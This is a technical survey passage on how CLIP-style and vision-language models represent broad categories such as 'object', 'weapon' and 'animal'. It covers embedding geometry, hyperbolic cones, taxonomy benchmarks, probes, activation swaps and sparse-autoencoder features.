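Nguyen and colleagues don't work out where a broad word sits, so what follows is an inference from their derivation. The word's vector lies along the same line as the average picture's vector, and the word's frequency determines whether it points towards the average picture or away from it. The ImageNet calculation had 1,375 concepts and about 1.28 million pictures, or roughly 932 captions per concept. If "object" appeared in 932 captions, its vector would be zero. With 2,000 captions it would point towards the average picture, and with 300 it would point directly away. The large-λ approximation for CLIP's own loss gives the same turning point.

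The word would not separate objects from anything else in any of these cases. If it pointed towards the average picture, it would score highest with whatever looked most like a typical training picture. This is compatible with the success of LERF, which uses "object" as a neutral baseline for other words.

The captions for "object" are unlikely to be spread so evenly. For any word that appears in the captions, one can rearrange the formula into two parts:

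a_k = (cN_k/λ)(z̄_k − z̄) + (M·N_k − N) / (2(M − 1)λ) · z̄.

The first part is the difference between the average picture captioned with the word, z̄_k, and the average picture overall. This difference is useful for "weapon" because it reflects what weapons look like, but for "object" it reflects only how caption writers use the word. If they mostly use it for things they can't identify, its vector will point towards pictures of such things, and ordinary mugs and guns may both score low. Lopsided captions could therefore directly cause a lopsided scope, even if the image encoder represented every object well.

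CLIP's fixed vector length could make this worse. The simplified model can give "object" a vector close to zero, but CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, so a small accidental bias in the captions could determine the word's whole direction. But CLIP's text encoder also learns from phrases such as "wooden object" and "found objects", which might give the word a more useful vector than the simplified model predicts.

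### Breadth as distance from an empty caption

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so "weapon" is as similar to "gun" as "gun" is to "weapon", and HAS doesn't show which word is broader. The earlier Radial Embedding framework, from Alper and Averbuch-Elor's *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (2024), measures how specific a text is by its distance from a root. The root is the embedding of an empty string, since an empty caption could go with any picture.

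The test for whether one text is a kind of another uses the exterior angle. If you walk straight from the root to "weapon" and then straight to "gun", the exterior angle is how far you turn at "weapon". A small turn means that "gun" lies farther out in roughly the same direction. For example, if the root is at (0, 0), "weapon" at (1, 0) and "gun" at (2, 1), walking from the root to "gun" via "weapon" takes a turn of 45°, while walking to "weapon" via "gun" takes a turn of about 162°. The test therefore correctly ranks "a gun is a weapon" above "a weapon is a gun".

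To test this, the researchers built HierarCaps, a dataset in which each picture has four captions, ordered from general to specific. For one picture, the captions are "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and a full sentence about a goat eating leaves. A language model wrote the shorter captions for 73,000 training pictures, and people checked and corrected the captions for another 1,000 test pictures.

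The table shows how well several models retrieved a picture's four captions, and how well distance from the root ordered them (1 is perfect). The last column gives the rank correlation between the exterior angle and ratings from HyperLex, a set of word pairs that people have rated for how strongly one is a kind of the other.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Order | HyperLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
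| CLIP, base size | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| CLIP, base size, fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| OpenCLIP, huge size | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| OpenCLIP, huge size, fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

Alper and Averbuch-Elor conclude that CLIP has an emergent understanding of hierarchies. The high scores for order are weaker evidence than they look, because the specific captions are also longer, and length alone might put them farther from an empty string. The gain from fine-tuning did remain when the researchers controlled for length. HyperLex mostly avoids this problem because it compares single words. Before fine-tuning, the largest model had almost no correlation with people's ratings on HyperLex, so a bigger model doesn't necessarily place its broad words better.

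The framework is also least reliable for the broadest words. If "object" were as general as an empty caption, it would lie at the root, where the exterior angle is undefined. If it lay very near the root, a tiny shift in its position could change the angle completely.

### Cones in hyperbolic space

Some researchers build the taxonomy into the training, usually by placing the vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the amount of room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of branches in a tree grows in much the same way with depth, so broad concepts can fit near the centre and their many members farther out.

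In this approach each broad concept has an entailment cone, a region that opens away from the centre and should contain all the concept's members. Huynh, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *ARGENT*, give the usual formula for the angle between a cone's axis and its edge:

ω = arcsin(2C / (√κ · r)),

where r is the length of the concept's vector (leaving out one extra coordinate that the curved space requires), κ sets the curvature and C is a constant. Shorter vectors have wider cones. With typical values of 0.1 for both C and κ, a concept with r = 1.265 has a cone that extends 30° to each side. At r = 0.6325 the cone reaches 90° and becomes half the space. Any closer to the centre, the formula has no solution, and existing models simply leave the angle at 90°.

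The loss penalises members that lie outside the cone of their broad concept. Training can reduce this loss by moving the members into the cone, but it can also take a shortcut and shorten the broad concept's vector until the cone is wide enough to hold almost anything. Members then only have to lie farther from the centre than the broad concept. Huynh and colleagues found that many vectors in two earlier models, MERU and HyCoCLIP, were this short. The broadest words are most at risk because they belong nearest the centre. A cone that covers half the space might do little harm for "object", but a cone that wide for "weapon" would also include teddy bears.

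ARGENT, the paper's model, uses a loss that directly reduces the exterior angle between a broad concept and its members, without a cone width. The loss acts less strongly when two pictures or two texts are already nearly identical. Another term discourages very short or very long vectors. The table compares base-sized models trained on the same 20.5 million image-text pairs. ARGENT builds on the design of HyCoCLIP, which also learns from cropped regions of the pictures and the phrases that describe them.

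| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Distance of predictions from the correct class in WordNet | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.9% | 3.87 | – |
| MERU | 36.2% | 3.98 | 55.5 |
| HyCoCLIP | 43.1% | 3.40 | 97.2 |
| ARGENT | 44.0% | 3.36 | 99.4 |

MERU did slightly worse than CLIP on both ordinary measures, so curved space didn't help by itself. The large improvement came with HyCoCLIP, which added the regions and phrases, and ARGENT's new loss added a little more.

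The researchers designed the entailment score after finding a fault in HierarCaps. In that benchmark, only a picture's own four captions count as correct, although "people" describes many pictures. When they removed the captions of the ten most similar pictures from the pool, the recall of a fine-tuned CLIP rose from 43.2% to 48.1%. Earlier scores on HierarCaps therefore understate how well models match general captions.

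The replacement test turns the exterior angle into a probability and checks whether a picture's own captions get higher values than captions of other pictures. ARGENT's score of 99.4 is less impressive because its training reduces the same angle that the test measures, and because the wrong captions in the test are all detailed. A model that matched "people" or "animal" with every picture could still do well, since the test includes no broad captions that are false.

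### Narrower words as perpendicular additions

A further proposal concerns what a model adds when it goes from a broad concept to a narrower one. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, suggest that the addition should be at right angles to the broad concept:

(a_child − a_parent) · a_parent = 0.

The toy vectors used earlier for erasing "macaw" meet this condition. The step from "bird" at (1, 0) to "macaw" at (1, 1) is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "bird".

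The idea comes from research on language models, where it is disputed. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues call the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and show that random, untrained vectors produce them too.

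Nguyen, Ding and Vidal checked the condition on CLIP's image vectors for ImageNet. The additions were close to perpendicular to their parents, whereas randomly chosen pairs were not. But the way they built the vectors may account for much of the result. They defined each broad concept as the average of its children, so the children's additions always sum to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. The condition therefore holds automatically on average, though individual children could still depart from a right angle in opposite directions. Like the image-side HAS test, this check doesn't test the text vector for the word "weapon".

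### Where the geometries conflict

The perpendicular condition can't hold exactly for the vectors that CLIP compares, because they all have length 1. By Pythagoras, adding something perpendicular to the parent makes the child longer, so the two have equal length only if they are identical. The condition can apply to averages of picture vectors, which have different lengths. Hyperbolic models also use length, placing broad concepts close to the centre. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can reflect breadth only through direction.

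A model can also satisfy the perpendicular condition and still fail HAS. Let "weapon" be (1, 0, 0), "gun" (1, 3, 0), "knife" (1, −3, 0) and "toy" (1, 0, 1). Both weapons are perpendicular additions to "weapon", yet their cosine with it is only 0.32, compared with 0.71 for "toy". To rule this out, the paper that introduces HAS also requires, in its own perpendicular construction, that the angle between parent and child shrink to a quarter or less at each step down the tree.

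Researchers disagree about whether ordinary flat space can represent a taxonomy. Huynh and colleagues argue that it distorts trees badly, and they describe the hierarchy that others have found in CLIP as "inconsistent, dataset-dependent, and difficult to control". Nguyen, Ding and Vidal calculate that their arrangement needs at least 38 dimensions for WordNet, and CLIP has 768. But 38 is only a minimum, because the angles also have to become very small in a deep tree. The researchers disagree partly about what to preserve. A word's scope depends mainly on relative distances, such as "gun" being closer to "weapon" than "toy" is, and these are much easier to preserve than every distance in a large tree.

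They also put the top of the tree in different places. It is at the centre of the space in the hyperbolic models, at the empty caption in Radial Embedding, and at zero by definition in the perpendicular scheme. The formula for caption training puts it on the line of the average picture. An empty caption spread evenly over all pictures would lie on the same line, so the formula and Radial Embedding may be closer than they seem. But if "object" were rarer than the average word and empty captions were common, "object" and the empty caption would point in opposite directions. "Object" would then be about as far from the Radial Embedding root as a text can be, and that framework would classify it as extremely specific, although it is one of the broadest words in English.

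## What happens to broad categories inside a model that answers in text?

A model that answers in text includes a language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text that a gun is a weapon and a sparrow is a bird. CLIP lacks this source of knowledge. If the text-answering model recognises a gun in a photograph, it could infer that the photograph shows a weapon, even if no caption in its training data called a gun a weapon. Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how reliably models do this.

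### The same photograph at every level

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested vision-language models with about one million four-choice questions built from six taxonomies. In each question, the model labels a photograph at one level of a taxonomy. For a photograph of an anemone fish, the correct answer is "vertebrate" at one level, "fish" at another, and "anemone fish" at the narrowest. All four options come from the same level, and the three wrong ones are the incorrect labels that SigLIP scores as most similar to the photograph.

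The main measure is the share of photographs for which the model gets every level right:

HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[f(xᵢ; Yⱼ) = yᵢⱼ].

Here f(xᵢ; Yⱼ) is the model's answer for photograph i at level j, yᵢⱼ is the correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product zero. The table lists this measure as the path score, alongside the leaf score, which counts only the narrowest level. All figures are percentages.

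| Model | Plants: leaf | Plants: path | ImageNet animals: leaf | ImageNet animals: path | ImageNet artifacts: leaf | ImageNet artifacts: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 27.5 | 4.5 | 65.5 | 34.4 | 80.8 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6 | 17.7 | 80.0 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0 | 32.8 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 85.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 59.6 | 84.0 | 25.1 |
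| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 35.5 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 86.1 | 27.6 |
| OpenCLIP (contrastive) | 28.1 | 0.2 | 81.1 | 12.6 | 83.6 | 9.1 |

Artifacts, human-made things such as jugs and abacuses, are the closest of these groups to "object". They also show the widest gap. Every model in the table named the narrow category correctly for more than 80% of the photographs, but none got the whole path right for more than 28%.

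The supplement to *The LLM Bottleneck* suggests two reasons. WordNet's middle categories for artifacts are abstract and vague, and photographs of artifacts often contain several things, so a model asked about a broad category may answer about the wrong one. Some of the answers counted as errors are nearly right. In one example, a model correctly chose "whiskey jug" and then chose "drink pitcher" where the taxonomy has "jug".

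The test is also very strict. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose correctly at 67% of the individual artifact levels, but a path can have seven levels, and one error fails the whole path. Using wrong options that are closely related to the right answer affects scores even more. When the researchers drew the wrong options at random, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's path score on plants rose from 17.7% to 70.1%. This means the model could usually identify a plant's category among unrelated alternatives and had most trouble with closely related ones.

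### Looking for the weak component

Information about a broad category could be lost in the image encoder, the projector or the language model. To find out where, Tan and colleagues averaged the image vectors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B at three points: after the encoder, after the projector and at the language model's last layer. At each point they trained a separate linear probe for each level of the taxonomy.

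The probes beat the model itself on both birds and plants, and they did about equally well at all three points. At the species level for plants, which has 4,271 classes, a probe reached about 65%, while the model managed 42% with only four options. The image vectors evidently keep the relevant information all the way through. But the probes learned from thousands of labelled pictures for exactly this task, so they don't show that the model has connected the information to a word like "vertebrate". (Such comparisons also depend on suitable controls.)

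The researchers then removed the pictures. They gave the language model the name of the plant, animal or artifact and asked the same questions about its broader categories. These are the path scores in percent:

| Model | Plants | Birds | ImageNet animals | ImageNet artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.2 | 63.9 | 68.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 84.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 42.3 |

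Tan and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck in open-source systems. Even when given the correct name, the 7-billion-parameter model fails on about a third of the plants, birds and ImageNet animals, so better vision alone couldn't fix the problem. Training on images isn't the cause either, because the original language models mostly did no better than the versions trained on images.

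The strongest support comes from fine-tuning on text. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model on plant taxonomy without any pictures, and its path score on photographs of plants rose by 4.1 points. Training with pictures, while still changing only the language model, raised the score by 11.7 points. After training with pictures, scores on the text questions rose more, from 64.2% to 84.9%, so part of the difficulty remains when the model starts from a photograph.

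It is less clear that the language model lacks the knowledge. Tan and colleagues trained probes on its vectors for species names, and the probes recovered the plant taxonomy almost perfectly in the deeper layers. They interpret this to mean that the vectors contain the taxonomy but the model fails to decode it into correct answers. The result may overstate what the model has learned, because a scientific name begins with the genus. A probe could learn the family of one *Draba* species and apply it to every other name that starts with *Draba*.

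Another experiment points to a problem with using the knowledge. The researchers put the full bird taxonomy into the prompt, so the text questions only required looking up the answer, yet the path score rose only from 66.3% to 74.8%. With photographs, adding the taxonomy lowered the score from about 44% to 33%, and asking the model to think step by step made almost no difference.

An orderly arrangement of vectors does not guarantee correct answers either. Park and colleagues proposed the perpendicular pattern for language models and reported it in models including Gemma-7B. Tan and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, both before and after image training. Yet Gemma-7B scored only 39.6% on the text questions about ImageNet animals.

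GPT-4o and the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL all scored between 41% and 43% on artifacts when answering in text, despite large differences elsewhere. Because these scores are so close, I think the taxonomy is probably more to blame than any of the models.

 That pattern is what one would expect if many of the artifact questions have no clearly correct answer.

### Open and closed models

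The title of Tan and colleagues' paper limits its claim to open-source models. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers stated a belief about vision models in general, which they narrowed to a conjecture about open-source models in the abstract published at CVPR 2026. They could not examine the internal vectors of closed models, and the only closed model they tested was GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

GPT-4o's language component is probably not its main weakness, since it answered almost all the text questions about plants and birds correctly. A rough calculation supports this. Qwen2.5-VL-72B would get its leaf score of 55% if it recognised 40% of the plant species and guessed the rest. Its path score of 33% would then be about 82% of the plants it recognised, close to its text score of 88%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 70%, far below its text score of 97%. However, Tan and colleagues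 used different versions of GPT-4o for pictures and text, so the difference between versions may explain some of that gap. These results are only weak evidence about current closed models.

### Withholding the word "animal"

If a language model supplies the broad category, a system should be able to apply "animal" to pictures without having seen a picture labelled "animal". Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* by controlling what the system learned from images.

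Researchers joined a language model to DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and froze both. They trained only the projector connecting the two, using questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" and photographs of 1,216 narrow categories. They withheld some or all of the questions about 53 broader categories, such as "bird", "tool" and "weapon", during training, then asked those questions about new photographs.

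The systems did better than chance even when their training had included no broad labels. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers) was 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. In tests on smaller models, replacing the trained language model with a randomly initialised one brought performance close to chance. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP, which was trained on captions, made no significant difference. The knowledge that a koala is an animal must therefore have come mostly from the language model.

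Xu and colleagues tested whether the system follows the rule that if a picture shows a crow, it shows a bird. They trained projectors on false labels. In one version, they shuffled labels within a broad category, so that pictures of penguins were labeled "crow". In the other, they shuffled labels across categories, so that pictures of kayaks were labeled "crow" and pictures of hummus were labeled "cardinal".

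| Training labels | Macro F1 on withheld broad categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within a category | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |
| Always the more common answer | 39.2 |

A score of 50 is about chance. The system generalised to "bird" when the pictures labelled with bird names looked alike, even if each had the wrong bird's name, but not when the pictures were a random assortment.

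This doesn't quite show that the language model needs categories that look coherent. It may instead have received conflicting evidence, since the projected vector for a kayak labelled "crow" may still carry a good deal of information about kayaks. A smaller experiment partly separates the two explanations. The researchers swapped the labels of whole categories, so that the names of weapons went with pictures of containers, for example. Each category still looked coherent but had the wrong pictures. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for correct labels and about 35 for chance. The difference between 51.5 and 57.5 was not significant.

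These systems are much simpler than commercial ones, and their largest language model had 8 billion parameters. They answered only yes-or-no questions in English, and the wrong categories were chosen at random. Performance was worst for the broadest categories, though only three of the 53 categories were at the top of a three-level chain such as "kitchen tool", "tool" and "hardware".

### Categories whose members look alike

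Training on images can also change how a language model handles broad words in text. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions also trained on images. Their test, TaxonomiGQA, replaces each picture with a written description. For example, the description might mention a dog on a surfboard, and the question might be whether there are any mammals. To get credit, a model must also correctly answer four versions of the question that use wrong categories, such as fruits.

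In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better, although the test contains no images. Two results suggest that this wasn't because the images taught the models new facts about categories. When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two versions in most pairs performed about equally well. The similarities between the models' vectors for different concepts were also nearly the same in both versions, with correlations of at least 0.95.

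The models differed when they had to use those facts in a question about a scene. In Qwen2.5, the internal vectors for questions with a correct broad category were more cleanly separated from those for questions with a wrong one in the version trained on images. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training improves how models use taxonomic knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself largely unchanged.

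The researchers suspected that visual similarity explains part of this improvement. Horses and other equines look alike, so pictures could reinforce the link between "horse" and "equine". Vertebrates include fish, birds and mammals, so pictures help less with that word. In the image-trained Qwen2.5, accuracy was higher for pairs of narrow and broad words whose pictures were more similar (a coefficient of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.19). For the text-only version, the coefficient was 0.23, with a standard error of 0.17. Only the first coefficient is statistically significant, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the analysis is correlational.

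Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own experiment, where more visually coherent categories transferred better from text to pictures. They measured a category's visual coherence by averaging the cosine similarity between DINOv2's vectors for all pairs of its pictures. How well the language model knew a category in text had no detectable effect on transfer.

"Object" should have low coherence. Real broad categories averaged 0.27, and the categories that Xu and colleagues made by shuffling labels at random averaged 0.12. "Object" covers a more or less random assortment of things, so its coherence in this dataset would probably be about 0.12 too. A model would then get close to the minimum help from the members of the category looking alike.

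Neither study tested the word "object". Qin and colleagues removed "entity", "material" and other words they judged too abstract. Xu and colleagues used only photographs centred on an object, which are as useless for testing "object" as ImageNet is. A useful test would also need pictures of sky, grass and water.

### How far the studies conflict

Tan and colleagues attribute failures with broad categories to the language model, while Xu and colleagues attribute successes to it. These findings are compatible, since both locate the broad category mainly in the language model, but the questions differed in difficulty. Deciding whether a koala is an animal or a tool is much easier than placing a moth in the right family among three similar ones, and scores in Tan and colleagues' own tests rose steeply when they used random alternatives.

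A more substantial disagreement is about what a model needs to improve. Tan and colleagues think the missing taxonomic knowledge has to come from pretraining. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that models already have much of it and need practice in using it. Tan and colleagues' probes, and the small benefit from putting the taxonomy in the prompt, fit this second view better than they fit Tan and colleagues' own recommendation. For obscure species, though, smaller models may not know the answer.

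The studies also differ on whether text knowledge predicts performance with pictures. For each open model, Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 to 0.95 between its path scores in text and in pictures, after adjusting the picture scores for leaf accuracy. Xu and colleagues found no such relation across categories. The first result uses only five taxonomies per model, and a taxonomy with vague categories would lower both scores even if text knowledge had no effect on performance with pictures. The second result concerns everyday categories that the language models mostly handled well, which leaves less variation to explain. Neither result settles the question for a word like "object", because language models correctly classify a mug as an object in text and the difficulty is in applying the word to pictures.

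### Two ways of training in a taxonomy

In 2026 one team published two methods that directly change a model's internal vectors. He, Tan and Peng (2026) introduced the first, TARA, in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*. TARA adds two objectives to ordinary reinforcement learning, both based on BioCLIP 2, a contrastive model trained on biological classifications. One moves the image vectors in a middle layer of the language model towards BioCLIP 2's vectors for the same picture. The other moves the vector for the first word of the answer towards BioCLIP 2's vector for the correct label at the requested level, such as family or species. BioCLIP 2 is needed only during training.

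*Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) describes the second method, HiR², which has no teacher. HiR² uses the name of each level to pick out the image vectors most relevant to it, then combines them into one vector for "plant", another for "flower" and so on. It maps these combined vectors into hyperbolic space and penalises any that lie outside their parent's entailment cone. A second penalty pushes apart categories with the same parent, so that similar flowers don't end up in the same place.

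The table gives path scores in percent. "Ordinary training" means the same fine-tuning without the new objectives.

| Method and model | Test | Before training | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, Qwen3-VL-2B | Plants | 6.5 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| TARA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Plants | 10.9 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| TARA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Animals | 16.7 | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| HiR², Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Animals (species used in training) | 15.9 | 14.1 | 18.1 |

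The gains are consistent but small, and the models still fail on most paths. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse, so part of HiR²'s gain only makes up for that loss. The method did much better on birds, raising the path score from 9.4% to 35.4%, and it also helped with species left out of training. Its improvements were larger at the broader levels, which suggests that it does more than help the model recognize species.

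The best place in the network to intervene is less certain. TARA worked best with its picture objective in the middle layer and its label objective in the last layer. He and colleagues describe HiR² as a way to regularise intermediate vectors, but it worked only at the last of the 28 layers. Applying it at layer 21 lowered the path score to 11.3%, and applying it at every layer lowered the score to 12.1%.

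TARA's teacher, BioCLIP 2, named 95% of plant species correctly in Tan et al.'s test but got the full taxonomic path right for only 38%. He et al. acknowledge that many hierarchies lie outside biology. Biology has an agreed tree with well-defined levels, but categories such as "tool", "container" and "weapon" overlap, and a training objective that forces them into a tree could teach the model the wrong boundaries.

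### Reading the image vectors in words

Probes need labels for each category in advance. Another approach is to take the vector for one piece of an image inside the language model and find the words whose vectors are most similar. Older versions compare the image vector with vectors from the model's input or output vocabulary. LatentLens (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the vectors of words in the context of a sentence.

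LatentLens first runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores vectors for the words at several layers. For each image vector, it then finds the five most similar stored vectors and returns their words and captions. For a piece of a church tower, for example, it might return "clocks" from a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the marked part of the image or was related to it. Its judgements agreed substantially with people's on a sample of 1,020. Across 15 models, LatentLens gave a fitting word for 68% of the image vectors, compared with 32% for the input vocabulary and 24% for the output vocabulary.

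At the language model's input, image vectors were most similar to word vectors from the middle layers, often the 8th or 16th. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It may help explain why Lee and colleagues found almost no similarity between average image and text vectors at their model's input, because the image vectors resemble words that the language model has already processed in context. The image vectors also changed little from layer to layer, which fits the finding that probes did equally well at the start and the end.

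Three of the ready-made models at first seemed much harder to interpret. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced this to a few word vectors that were the nearest match for most image vectors, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these "hubs", and about 50% to 80% of the image vectors then had fitting words at every layer. A broad word could easily be mistaken for such a hub. If "object" appeared among the matches for every part of every image, the reason might be its broad meaning or just that its vector is close to every image vector.

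LatentLens also can't show that a broad word is missing. The captions mostly name specific things, so a vector for part of a mug will probably match "mug" or "handle" first, even if it is fairly similar to "object". Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

### Turning a dog into a cat

Changing the internal vectors gives more direct evidence about what the model uses. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, does this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic. The lens estimates how much a small change to the vectors at one layer would, on average over many inputs, affect each word's chance of appearing in the output. This gives every word a direction inside the model.

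An experiment in the post measured how much of the "dog" and "cat" directions the vectors contained, then exchanged the two amounts. An exact exchange made the model's answer ambiguous between dog and cat, and a swap 1.25 to 1.5 times as strong changed the answer. For one photograph, the model described a Dalmatian on a grassy field before the swap and a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass" after it. Swapping the directions for two words unrelated to the picture had no effect. When a dog was next to a cup, swapping "dog" and "cat" did not change how the model identified the cup.

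The name and the spots therefore seem to be at least partly separate in this model. Other swaps were less precise. For a photograph of a parking lot, replacing "car" with "plane" made the model describe a plane in the sky with a white car in front of it. The "plane" direction evidently encodes some of what usually surrounds planes. A direction for "object" might likewise encode whatever tends to accompany that word in text.

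The post describes the dog's broad category as having flipped, but "dog" and "cat" are about equally broad, and both are animals, so "animal" could have stayed the same. One could test the broad category by replacing "dog" with "hammer" and asking whether the picture shows an animal. The answer should change if the model works out "animal" from "dog", but it might stay the same, as the spots did, if the model represents "animal" separately.

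The wording of that question would matter. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" when asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs without one. Its internal vectors still distinguished the missing lamp from things that were present, with the correct words at a median rank of 16 out of 32,000 and "lamp" at rank 111. When the question offered a choice between a lamp and what the picture showed, the model was right in 77 of 78 cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a related problem in Tan and colleagues' bird test, where its path score fell from about 44% to 16% when yes-or-no questions replaced the four options. A "yes" to "Is there an object in this image?" is therefore very weak evidence that the model has applied the word to anything in the picture. The post covers only one older model and 39 main photographs, so its swaps are best taken as a demonstration of the method.

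## Do models have separate internal features for broad concepts?

If a model represents "animal" separately from "dog", some part of its internal vectors should respond to dogs, cats and sparrows alike. The simplest place to look is a neuron, a single entry in the vector, but most neurons respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues) describes CLIP neurons that fire for anything from cellphones to rulers. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Whether a feature for "object" turns up depends on the model, but also a good deal on how researchers train the autoencoder.

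### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

For a vector x from the model, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b)), then x̂ = W_dec f + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, each column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the model's space, and b is a fixed vector that the autoencoder adds every time. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

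The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the largest activations, about 20 per image in most of Pach and colleagues' experiments. Training uses no concept labels, so the autoencoder's features are whichever directions reconstruct the vectors well with only a few active at once.

A small dictionary has to use its features for broad patterns, and these can split into narrower features as the dictionary grows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 features on a small language model that writes children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000, the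 corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Both dictionaries were trained on the same language model, so failing to find a broad feature may only mean that the dictionary was large.

An autoencoder trained on ImageNet could lack an "object" feature even if the model represented objects well. If every training picture shows an object, whatever their representations share as a result is constant, so the autoencoder's fixed vector b can supply it without any feature.

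### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. For example, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks might replace a single feature for punctuation marks. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but does not fire when a particular narrow feature does, as happened with "Lily".

A toy example shows why training favours absorption. Let the first number in a vector stand for what all objects share and the second for what sets guns apart, so a mug is (1, 0) and a gun is (1, 1). Both of these dictionaries rebuild the two vectors exactly:

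| Dictionary | "Object" feature on the mug | "Object" feature on the gun | "Gun" feature on the gun | Features active for the gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Object" is (1, 0), "gun" is (0, 1) | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Object" is (1, 0), "gun" is (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary needs only one feature for the gun, so the limit on active features favours it. Its "object" feature fires on mugs and teddy bears but not on guns, even though the gun's vector has a 1 in the first position, like the mug's. A probe trained on the original vectors would find that 1, but someone who inspected only the dictionary's "object" feature might conclude that the model doesn't treat guns as objects. If the same thing happened with knives, bottles and suitcases, the model's concept of "object" would appear to have many gaps that are really in the dictionary.

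*A is for Absorption* (2024), the original study of absorption, examined features for the first letter of a word in Google's Gemma language models. It measured splitting by training a probe on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. Adding a second feature raised the F1 score sharply for words starting with "L", which suggests that two features split the representation of that letter, but barely changed it for "N". Absorption was more common in dictionaries that were larger or allowed fewer active features.

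### Matryoshka autoencoders

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, counters absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another. The first m₁ features have to rebuild the vector on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up all the errors:

Σₘ ‖x − (W_dec f)₁…ₘ − b‖²,

where the subscript means using only the first m features. Early features have to be useful for almost every input, so they tend to carry coarse content, and later ones add detail.

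In the toy example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "object" feature. If the feature fires on the gun, it rebuilds (1, 0) and the squared error is 1. If it does not fire, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. Training now favors keeping "object" active on guns and leaving only the difference, (0, 1), to the "gun" feature.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known tree of features. In the ordinary autoencoder, the parent feature stopped activating when its child features were active, a problem called absorption. The Matryoshka version recovered the tree almost exactly. It also reduced absorption on the language model Gemma-2-2B, though its reconstructions were slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the method doesn't fully fix these problems.

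### A score that rewards narrow features

To measure how well a feature in a vision model sticks to one concept, Pach and colleagues introduced the monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the feature:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summing over all pairs of pictures n and m.

Here aₙ is the feature's activation on picture n, rescaled from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for pictures n and m from a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2.

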